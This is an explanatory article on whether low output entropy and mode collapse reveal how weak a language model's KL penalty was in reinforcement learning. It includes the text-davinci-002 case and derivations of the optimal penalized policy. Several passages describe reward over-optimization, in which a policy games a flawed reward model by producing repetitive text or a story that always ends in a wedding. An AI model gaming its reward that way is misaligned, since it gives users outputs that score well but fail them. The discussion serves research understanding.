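# Output entropy and diversity collapse as evidence of how strongly a language model was regularized in reinforcement learning

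## The KL penalty, output entropy and the inference between them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers turn it into a chat assistant through several rounds of further training. Some rounds use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses, a scoring function grades them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point, but few publish its size, so some observers try to infer it from the finished assistant. If the assistant gives nearly the same answer every time, they conclude that the penalty was weak. Whether that follows depends on what the penalty does and on what else can make a model repeat itself.

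### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and may respond to a question with more questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to imitate example responses that people or other models wrote. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and, according to *Lecture 1* of a course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, often also to repeat particular token sequences.

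Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. An RL algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a reward model or RL. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the assistant's code.

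Post-training recipes have grown larger and more complex. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, describes OpenAI's InstructGPT as a three-step process: SFT on about 10,000 examples, a reward model trained on 33,000 prompts, and RL on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and an RLVR stage of about 10,000 prompts. By 2026 several developers were training a set of specialist models, each with its own SFT and RL, and then training a single student to imitate them all. Kimi K3 had nine of these teachers and Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. An assistant made this way has no single KL penalty to infer, because each RL run had its own starting point and settings, and the final model may have picked up its habits by imitating the specialists.

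### The objective and its penalty

In RL terms the model is a policy, $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The penalty compares it with a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood when RL began, and so often the SFT model. Training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

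the expected reward minus a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. For a given prompt the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the trained and reference policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

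Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0. Moving to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, at a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. If β is 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.037, much less than the 0.4 gain in reward. If β is 2, the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, so the policy scores worse than the reference policy on the overall objective. The objective has an exact optimal solution, in which β sets how sharply probability increases with reward. Real responses are far too numerous to sum over, so training code samples a response from the current policy and estimates the KL divergence from the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to its tokens.

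*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI paper on training models to summarize Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy exploring and deters it from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

The second reason is over-optimization. A reward model only approximates what people like, so a policy optimized hard enough against it finds responses that score well but that people wouldn't like. Lambert's examples of the symptoms include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect by using a large "gold" reward model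 in place of human judges and training smaller proxy reward models on its labels. Optimizing a policy against a proxy first raised the gold score and then lowered it.

A penalty limits this damage by limiting how far the policy can move from the reference model. It does not correct the reward itself, which is why *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they suspected the result was sensitive to their training settings.

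Outsiders therefore have a reason to care about β, since anyone deciding how far to trust an assistant would like to know how hard its developer optimized against a flawed reward and what restrained the model. They can seldom find out what β was. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, and in the preface to the commercial edition, Manning's *The RLHF Book*, he says he is "consistently shocked by how little of the information is public". However, anyone can sample the models' outputs.

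### Measuring how concentrated a model is

Token entropy is the measure closest to the mathematics. At each position the model has a distribution over the next token, and the entropy of that distribution is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. If there are two possible tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two tokens. It falls to 0.33 nats at 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.06 nats at 0.99 and 0.01. Researchers usually average the entropy over the positions in many responses.

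Unlike KL divergence, which compares two distributions, entropy describes only one. If a reference policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and training swaps those probabilities, the entropy stays at 0.33 nats, but the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1.76 nats.

The average over tokens also differs from the entropy of whole responses and of final answers, a distinction made in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). None of the three measures whether the likely responses are correct. A low value means only that the model's continuations are predictable from its own probabilities. The average can miss repetition that any reader would notice. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* gave the example of a model whose stories all end in a wedding party. Such a model may still have many plausible choices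 for each token leading up to the ending.

Output diversity, the degree to which complete responses to one prompt differ, therefore needs measures of its own. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* keeps the two apart and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently. Three diversity measures recur in this literature, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use all of them:

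- Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) counts the different runs of one to five tokens in a set of responses, with a correction so that short responses do not look more varied than long ones.
- Sentence-embedding distance (SBERT, after the Sentence-BERT network that computes it) turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning and takes one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs, so that 0 means identical in meaning.
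- The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs: sixteen copies of one response score 1, and sixteen wholly unrelated responses score 16.

Sixteen paraphrases of one joke would score well on EAD and badly on the other two measures. "Diversity collapse", or mode collapse, means a large loss of output diversity compared with an earlier version of the same model, so identifying it requires access to that earlier version.

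Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80 percent, about 80 percent of them are correct. Observers associate poor calibration with low entropy because a model that concentrates its probability on one answer will appear confident whether or not that answer is likely to be correct.

Every measure that relies on sampled text also depends on the sampling temperature $T$, which the operator chooses at generation time. The software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 2. An observer who sees only text and does not know the temperature cannot tell a concentrated model from a less concentrated one sampled at a lower temperature.

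### The inference

Optimizing a reward concentrates probability on a few responses, and the KL penalty resists that concentration. The inference is that if an assistant's outputs are highly concentrated, its developer used a weak penalty.

The claim that reward optimization concentrates probability is well supported. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that if training maximizes only expected reward, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for highest. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the search over responses is exhaustive, because the objective includes no reward for variety. In their account, a KL penalty prevents this by making the best policy a modified version of the original distribution. *Benefits and Pitfalls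 of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly finds, in a theoretical analysis of planning tasks, that diversity keeps falling without a KL term, and that adding the term preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

*ReToolSQL* (2026) gives an example of this in practice, from training Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to write database queries. Without a KL penalty (β = 0), the model's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within the first 40 steps and stayed low. A schedule that set β to 0.005 at the start, 0.001 from step 40 and zero from step 80 slowed the decline, and accuracy kept improving past the point where the unpenalized run had levelled off.

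Observers understandably use low output diversity to infer how a model was trained. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, treats a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of RLHF and similar methods. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* applies this link by probing a model for collapsed entropy to detect which data its developer used in RL.

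The ReToolSQL result compares two runs on one model, but an outsider has only one assistant to observe. To infer a weak penalty from its concentrated output, the outsider must also assume that little else would have concentrated this model to the same degree. SFT on narrow data, DPO, or a reference policy that was already narrow before RL might have done so. It is also disputed whether the penalty reliably resists concentration. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the penalized objective itself often has a collapsed distribution as its target.

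### What an observer might be trying to learn

"Weakly regularized" is imprecise. Someone who uses it may want to know whether the developer used RL at all, what β was, how far the final model is from its reference policy (its KL distance), or how much the training optimized the reward. Each of these can change while others stay the same.

A large KL distance from the original model is not evidence of RL, because DPO and SFT also move a model away from its starting point. DPO involves no RL, yet it has a reference policy and its own coefficient β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in DPO and related methods too, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for RL also described how these models' win rates changed with KL distance. SFT can move a model even further than RL does. In experiments Lambert reports,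 models trained with RL stayed closer to the original than models trained with SFT that had learned the new task equally well.

The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence, but how far a policy moves from its reference also depends on how much it can gain by moving and how long it trains. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A short run with β at zero can therefore end closer to its reference policy than a long run with a positive β. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, which slows the drift whatever the value of β.

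Some developers have set a target KL divergence and let β vary. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes how the first paper to apply RLHF to language models did this with a controller that adjusted β by up to 2 percent at each update, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. Runs with different random seeds reached the same divergence. The final β in such a run is a by-product of keeping the divergence near the target. Later practice moved to a small constant β, or in many RLVR recipes to no KL term.

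KL distance is a poor guide to how much a developer optimized the reward. The clearest example is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the reward model picks the best, with no training. The KL divergence of this procedure from ordinary sampling is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and only about 10 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that RL produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, and they advised against using KL to compare methods. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without raising the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal. The relation is loose even within RL. At the same KL distance, Gao and colleagues' runs with a KL penalty had reached a higher proxy reward than their runs without one.

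## A case report: text-davinci-002 and the mistaken attribution to RLHF

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022) was an early public attempt to infer a model's training from its outputs. Its author was janus, a pseudonymous researcher at Conjecture, an AI alignment startup, and its original title ended with "due to RLHF". janus compared OpenAI's davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with its newer text-davinci-002, which followed instructions. Anyone could query both models through OpenAI's programming interface (API). The API also returned the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so users could see how certain a model was without estimating it from repeated samples.

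### What janus observed

One test asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and supplied the start of the reply, "Ok, the integer is". The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. text-davinci-002 had a much stronger preference, for 97. Under other wordings, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10 to 70 percent. An even spread would give each integer about 1 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, which had described janus's experiments that September, reports a prompt on which the newer model gave 63 a probability of 36 percent. The older model had no such strong preference at the same temperature.

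People asked for a random number favor certain numbers, so a model that imitates people might be right to do the same. janus therefore tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 still favored the highest number, giving the six on a six-sided die a probability of more than 73 percent. But when janus had it continue a Python session that printed a random number, its distribution was flatter than davinci's.

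The other well-known example was the question "Are bugs real?" At a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 gave very similar responses, all saying that the question has no one answer, and many of the individual tokens had probabilities above 99 percent. davinci's responses varied widely. But text-davinci-002's answer was less fixed than its token probabilities suggested. When readers ran the question by itself, the response began with "Yes" 38 percent of the time and with "There", the first word of the evasive answer, 36 percent of the time.

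At first janus suspected that the model had overfitted to training examples about controversial questions. That seemed less likely once the same narrowness appeared in material far from those examples, including a joke story about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA, where the narrator kept walking out in the model's completions. RLHF seemed a better explanation because a base model learns to match the uncertainty in its training text, whereas RL tends to remove uncertainty, as several commenters on the post also argued.

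### The correction

Eleven days later janus published a correction, which is now at the top of *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI then released an index of its models that listed the method as FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

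Fine-tuning of this kind does not normally include a KL penalty, so anyone who had taken the preference for 97 as a sign of a small β would probably have been estimating a coefficient that didn't exist.

OpenAI's own publications had encouraged the mistake. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented RLHF as the core technique behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models and announced that these were now the default on the API. Only a footnote disclosed that the API versions came from a "similar but slightly different training method". janus found the footnote after the sources had come forward. By then, janus had spent months telling dozens of people that the model's oddities were effects of RLHF, and nobody had objected. The oddities had strengthened janus's belief that the model was trained with RLHF, because RLHF seemed to explain them so well. This reasoning was circular,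 since janus inferred the training method from the outputs and then used it to explain them, with no independent support for either step.

The observations still hold after the correction because they record what the model did. The guess about their cause was wrong, but perhaps not by much. Training only on top-rated outputs is a way of optimizing for human ratings, and some researchers count it as a form of RL. The outputs came from a mix of earlier models, whose training OpenAI did not specify. Although the correction rules out RL on text-davinci-002 itself, some of those earlier models may have gone through RLHF, and text-davinci-002 could have acquired their tendencies by training on their outputs.

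### The comparison with text-davinci-003

OpenAI soon released text-davinci-003, which allowed a more direct check. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI trained this model with PPO against a reward model. In March 2023 a second Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared the entropy of next-token predictions from text-davinci-003, text-davinci-002 and a base model.

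The comparison used five prompts. Two were janus's: the random-integer question and a longer version in which a user chats with an AI assistant. A third asked for a number "uniformly at random" between 1 and 100, and the last two had the model fill in the output of a Python session and a shell command. The collapse onto 97 did not recur in text-davinci-003. On janus's two prompts, it was the fine-tuned model that looked collapsed. Across four of the prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. The RLHF model's entropy was sometimes higher than the base model's, and on the "uniformly at random" prompt the base model had the lowest entropy of the three.

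The post also reran the story about LaMDA's lawyer on davinci. Somebody left in six of the first ten completions, and three more got stuck repeating themselves. Although janus had attributed these departures to later training, they also appeared in davinci, which had none. However, the temperature of 0.3 would have made davinci's output less varied anyway.

This was enough to show that RLHF does not always produce the behavior janus had described, but it was weak evidence about RLHF in general. The first version of the follow-up post used davinci as the base model, but OpenAI had built both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on a later one, code-davinci-002. (janus had made the same comparison, but suspected in a footnote that davinci was the wrong base.) After commenters pointed out the error, a revised version added code-davinci-002 and no longer had the most striking result, a prompt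 on which the base model's entropy was by far the lowest. OpenAI was by then withdrawing code-davinci-002 from the API, which would leave outsiders without the right model to compare against.

Five prompts is also a very small sample, and all five asked for a number. Two imitated computer sessions, the one format in which janus had already found text-davinci-002 to be fairly random. Survey questions gave a different result for text-davinci-003. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared the entropy of several models' answers to multiple-choice opinion polls and found that text-davinci-003 tended to put most of its probability on a single option, while human respondents' answers varied a good deal.

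Even the entropy figures were uncertain, because the API did not return a probability for every token. The post drew error bars to show the most entropy the missing tokens could add, and these bars can be wide. If a tenth of the probability is missing, it contributes 0.23 nats if it all belongs to one token and about 1.3 nats if it is spread evenly over 50,000. For comparison, an even choice among the 101 integers from 0 to 100 has an entropy of 4.62 nats.

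The models also did not always perform the same task when given the same prompt. On the "uniformly at random" prompt, text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer with a number in the range. When a reader tried janus's die prompt on text-davinci-003, the model gave almost no probability to the numbers 1 to 6 and a lot to placeholders such as "X". Comparing entropies in such cases is weak evidence of which model tends to vary its answer more.

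The comparison also did not isolate the effect of RL, because OpenAI had not said which supervised stages text-davinci-003 went through before PPO, and they may have included FeedME. The post acknowledged much of this. It noted that the GPT-4 report, released after the post was written, gave an example of RLHF lowering entropy, and it claimed only that there was no strong argument that RLHF causes more collapse than fine-tuning does.

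### The argument from the KL penalty

The follow-up also gave a theoretical reason to expect its result. RLHF penalizes the model for diverging from the base model, and if the KL divergence between two distributions is small enough, their entropies must be close. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it should allow entropy to collapse more easily.

The mathematical point is correct for a finite vocabulary, but it concerns the model's final KL distance, and a model can collapse considerably even at a moderate distance. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the 101 integers an equal chance. A trained policy that puts 36 percent on one of them and divides the rest equally has an entropy of 3.60 nats, down from 4.62, at a KL divergence of 1.01 nats. Total collapse onto one integer has a KL divergence of 4.62 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.46, so the collapsed policy beats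 the reference policy whenever the chosen integer's reward is more than 0.46 above the average. The post acknowledged that the constants in its bound might be too large to matter in practice.

It also misidentified the reference policy. In the InstructGPT recipe, which the online notes *instruct gpt* reproduce, the reference policy was the SFT model. If SFT has already narrowed the outputs, the penalty keeps the policy close to that narrower distribution and discourages a return to the base model's variety.

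The same recipe included another restraint that could have kept text-davinci-003's entropy high. OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training data into the RL stage, and found that this protected the model's other abilities better than a larger KL coefficient did. If OpenAI used the recipe for text-davinci-003, the model's high entropy could be due to this mixing rather than a strong KL penalty. In the comments, the follow-up's author recalled that a paper from the AI developer Anthropic mentioned in passing that the KL penalty might be completely irrelevant.

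### Gwern's objection: high entropy, same ending

The most substantial reply came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had generated a lot of poetry with these models. Gwern found davinci the most diverse, text-davinci-002 next and text-davinci-003 the worst. When Gwern spent a few hours generating Japanese waka verse, text-davinci-002 changed topic and form with ease, while text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card sentiment and not one usable poem. These are one reader's impressions, and Gwern had little experience with code-davinci-002, but the follow-up found the opposite order for the two later models on janus's prompts.

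Gwern argued that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. A grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent may have many equally good moves at every turn, all of which lead to victory.

Gwern's language-model example was a model that ended every story with a wedding party. OpenAI had accidentally over-optimized it against a reward model for positive sentiment, and Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI at the time, had told janus about it. The transition to the wedding usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The account is anecdotal, and the tests behind it used only prompts from a fiction dataset.

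Token entropy can be high even when a story's ending is fixed. Suppose a story contains 200 points at which two words are equally likely, and every combination leads to a wedding. These choices produce about 139 nats of entropy and more than 10^60 different stories, but the entropy of the ending is zero.

janus had seen something similar on a small scale. After text-davinci-002 had answered "Are bugs real?", janus rewrote part of its second sentence and had it continue from there at a temperature of 0. The text in between adapted to the change, but the last sentence, which left the matter up to the individual, came out word for word the same. With other edits the wording shifted while the conclusion usually survived.

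Gwern suggested comparing whole responses by their embeddings. The follow-up's author had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model and given up, because the model placed similar completions far apart. The disagreement therefore ended with one side relying on an entropy measurement and the other on a reader's judgment. Later work, including *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity at each stage of training. Gwern's page on *mode collapse* now attributes the problem to both RLHF and instruction tuning.

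Measuring content would show whether a model repeats itself, but the cause could still be something other than the reward. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) studies a recent parallel to the wedding parties, in which models keep writing stories about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, and looks for the source of this habit in their training data.

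## How penalty strength shapes entropy in theory

Conjecture's follow-up post treated the KL penalty as a limit on how far entropy can fall. The penalized objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate how entropy changes as the penalty weakens. A weaker penalty always lets the optimal policy move further from its reference policy, but whether this lowers entropy depends on which responses earn the reward.

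### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt, and suppose that the policy can give the possible responses any probabilities that sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best choice with a Lagrange multiplier, $c$, which enforces the condition on the sum. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability $\pi(y)$ is zero:

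$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + c = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

Each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z$, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z$ by the same factor. A response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability, however large its reward.

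This form is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, with β as the temperature. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it from physics through control theory, where Kappen and Todorov derived it in the 2000s, to language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it. DPO's training objective comes from the same formula.

Real training may not reach the optimal policy, but it does aim there. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the objective as

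$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\left[\ln Z - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right].$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on the policy being trained, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$. The coefficient β therefore helps determine the target $\pi^*$, as well as limiting how far the policy moves.

### KL distance and entropy as the penalty weakens

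Write λ for 1/β, so that λ is zero under an infinitely strong penalty and grows as the penalty weakens. As λ increases, the average of any fixed quantity under the optimal policy changes at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with the reward. The average reward therefore rises at the rate Var(r), the variance of the reward across the policy's responses. The KL distance equals $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \ln Z$, and $\ln Z$ itself rises at the rate $\mathbb{E}[r]$. When we differentiate, the two terms in $\mathbb{E}[r]$ cancel and leave

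$$\frac{d}{d\lambda} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r).$$

Variance is never negative, so the KL distance keeps growing as long as the policy's responses differ in reward. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) gives the same result for weights over an ensemble, and adds that exactly one value of λ matches a given KL budget.

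Entropy offers no such guarantee. It equals $\ln Z - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \mathbb{E}[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}]$, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{dH}{d\lambda} = -\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r) - \mathrm{Cov}(r, \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term can only lower entropy, while the second can lower or raise it. If the better-rewarded responses were already likely under the reference policy, the covariance is positive and entropy falls faster. If they were unlikely, the covariance is negative and pushes entropy up. When λ is close to zero, the first term nearly vanishes, so the covariance alone determines whether entropy rises or falls at the start.

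Inferring regularization strength from output entropy works best when the reference policy is uniform. The covariance is then zero, and each nat of KL distance reduces entropy by exactly one nat. Few prompts meet this condition, because a language model nearly always assigns some responses higher probability than others.

These formulas describe the entropy of the distribution over whole responses. That entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a response, so the average entropy per token can fall just because responses have become longer.

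### A two-answer example

Suppose a prompt has two answers, a common one with a reference probability of 0.9 and a rare one with a reference probability of 0.1. One answer earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0.

| Answer that earns 1 | β | Probabilities (common, rare) | Entropy (nats) | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | – | 0.900, 0.100 | 0.325 | 0 |
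| Rare | 0.455 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| Rare | 0.228 | 0.100, 0.900 | 0.325 | 1.758 |
| Common | 0.455 | 0.988, 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Common | 0.228 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.098 |

When the rare answer earns the reward, weakening the penalty first brings the two answers' probabilities closer together. At β = 0.455, entropy has more than doubled and reached the maximum for two answers. Halving β then swaps the two original probabilities, which returns entropy to its original value. Weakening the penalty further drives entropy toward zero.

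When the rare answer earns the reward, the derivative of entropy with respect to λ is $q(1-q)(\ln 9 - \lambda)$, where $q$ is the rare answer's current probability and 9 is the reference odds in favor of the common answer. Entropy therefore rises until λ reaches ln 9, or about 2.197 (1/λ ≈ 0.455), and then falls. If the common answer earns the reward instead, the derivative is $q(1-q)(-\ln 9 - \lambda)$, which is negative for every positive λ.

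At β = 0.455, entropy is either 0.693 or 0.066 nats, depending on which answer is right. The policy with the lower entropy has moved less from the reference. If both answers earn 1, the policy stays at its reference whatever β is. Entropy alone cannot distinguish that policy from one trained hard toward the rare answer. This ambiguity affects any attempt to recover β from outputs.

The effect of a given β also depends on the reference policy's accuracy. For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman calculates the β at which 90 percent of the optimal policy's responses are correct. It is about 0.23 if 10 percent of the reference policy's responses are correct and 0.45 if half are. If 90 percent are already correct, β is infinite, because no change is needed. He concludes that results from different base models trained with the same β are hard to compare.

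### Reward gaps, ties and the switch between modes

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues use the same solution to compare any two responses. Dividing one optimal probability by the other removes $Z$:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

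If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy but their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.1 makes the better one $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other under the optimal policy. If β is 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, the better one becomes $e^{100}$ times as likely, a factor of more than 10^43. A reward model can easily score two good jokes 0.1 apart because of differences that don't matter to readers. With such a small β, the optimal policy would in practice produce only the higher-scoring joke. This is the strongest theoretical support for reading repetition as a sign of a weak penalty, at least where a reward model gives finely graded scores.

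If two responses earn the same reward, however, the last term is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at every β. Such ties are common in RLVR because every correct answer usually earns 1. A correct solution that was 15 times less likely than another correct one before training is therefore still 15 times less likely at the optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues count both cases as collapse because they call a policy multimodal only if all of its high-reward responses have high probability. A policy that inherits a lopsided preference fails this test. But when rewards are tied, the optimal policy is no narrower among the correct answers than the reference policy was, so preserving the ratio is not diversity collapse in the usual sense.

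When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, they are equally likely only when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log reference probability. The paper's example has 100 possible tokens and two favored regions, or modes. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, and the other has a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. The switch should therefore come at 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In simulated training, the preference did change from the mode that was likelier under the reference model to the one with the higher reward as β went from 0.15 to 0.10. In the two-answer example, the switch comes at 0.455. In both examples, the two modes are most evenly balanced at an intermediate β, and raising or lowering β from there favors one of them.

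GX-Chen and colleagues also tested tied rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model had favored. The formula does not predict this, because the optimal policy would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Something in the training process must have made the outputs less varied than the optimal policy's.

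A proposed remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation, raises the reward of each good but unlikely response just enough to make all good responses equally probable in the target distribution. With this change, many runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often at the same values of β.

In a second experiment, with a reward model and open-ended chat prompts, whether ordinary RL reduced diversity depended on the measure. The variety of wording in Qwen3-1.7B's responses rose from 0.41 to about 0.50 on the EAD measure, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193.

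The results above assume the usual KL penalty, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but some developers penalize the reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, may have estimated the reverse version by accident. With the reverse penalty, the optimal policy is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards still keep their reference ratio. If a prompt has just two responses, equally likely at first, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one about 200 times as likely as the other, compared with $e^{100}$ times under the usual penalty. The same published β can therefore imply very different amounts of concentration, depending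 on how the code computes the penalty.

### Typicality bias

Tied responses keep their ratio only if the reward really treats them equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings do not, because people tend to prefer familiar text. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met often and judge easily processed statements to be truer. In their model, the reward is the response's true usefulness plus a bonus for typicality, which they measure by its log-probability under the reference policy:

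$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

They also include a noise term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so has no effect on the optimum. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

The bonus raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, so equally useful responses no longer keep their original ratio. In the two-answer example, if both answers are equally good and α equals β, the exponent is 2. The probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012, with an entropy of 0.066 nats. Rewarding only the common answer at β = 0.455 gives the same probabilities, as does sampling from the untrained reference policy at a temperature of 0.5.

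Under this bias, a smaller β does sharpen the policy, as the observers' inference requires. But among equally useful responses, the amount of sharpening depends only on the ratio α/β, so a strong penalty with strongly biased raters could produce the same distribution over those responses as a weak penalty with nearly unbiased raters.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. From 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, they estimated an α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure typicality and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base. This is good evidence that raters prefer more likely text, but responses with equal correctness ratings can still differ in other ways, and raters may prefer typical text because it is clearer. The values of α are harder to use. They were estimated from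 log-likelihood per token, but the formula needs the log-probability of the whole response, so 0.57 cannot be substituted directly into the exponent.

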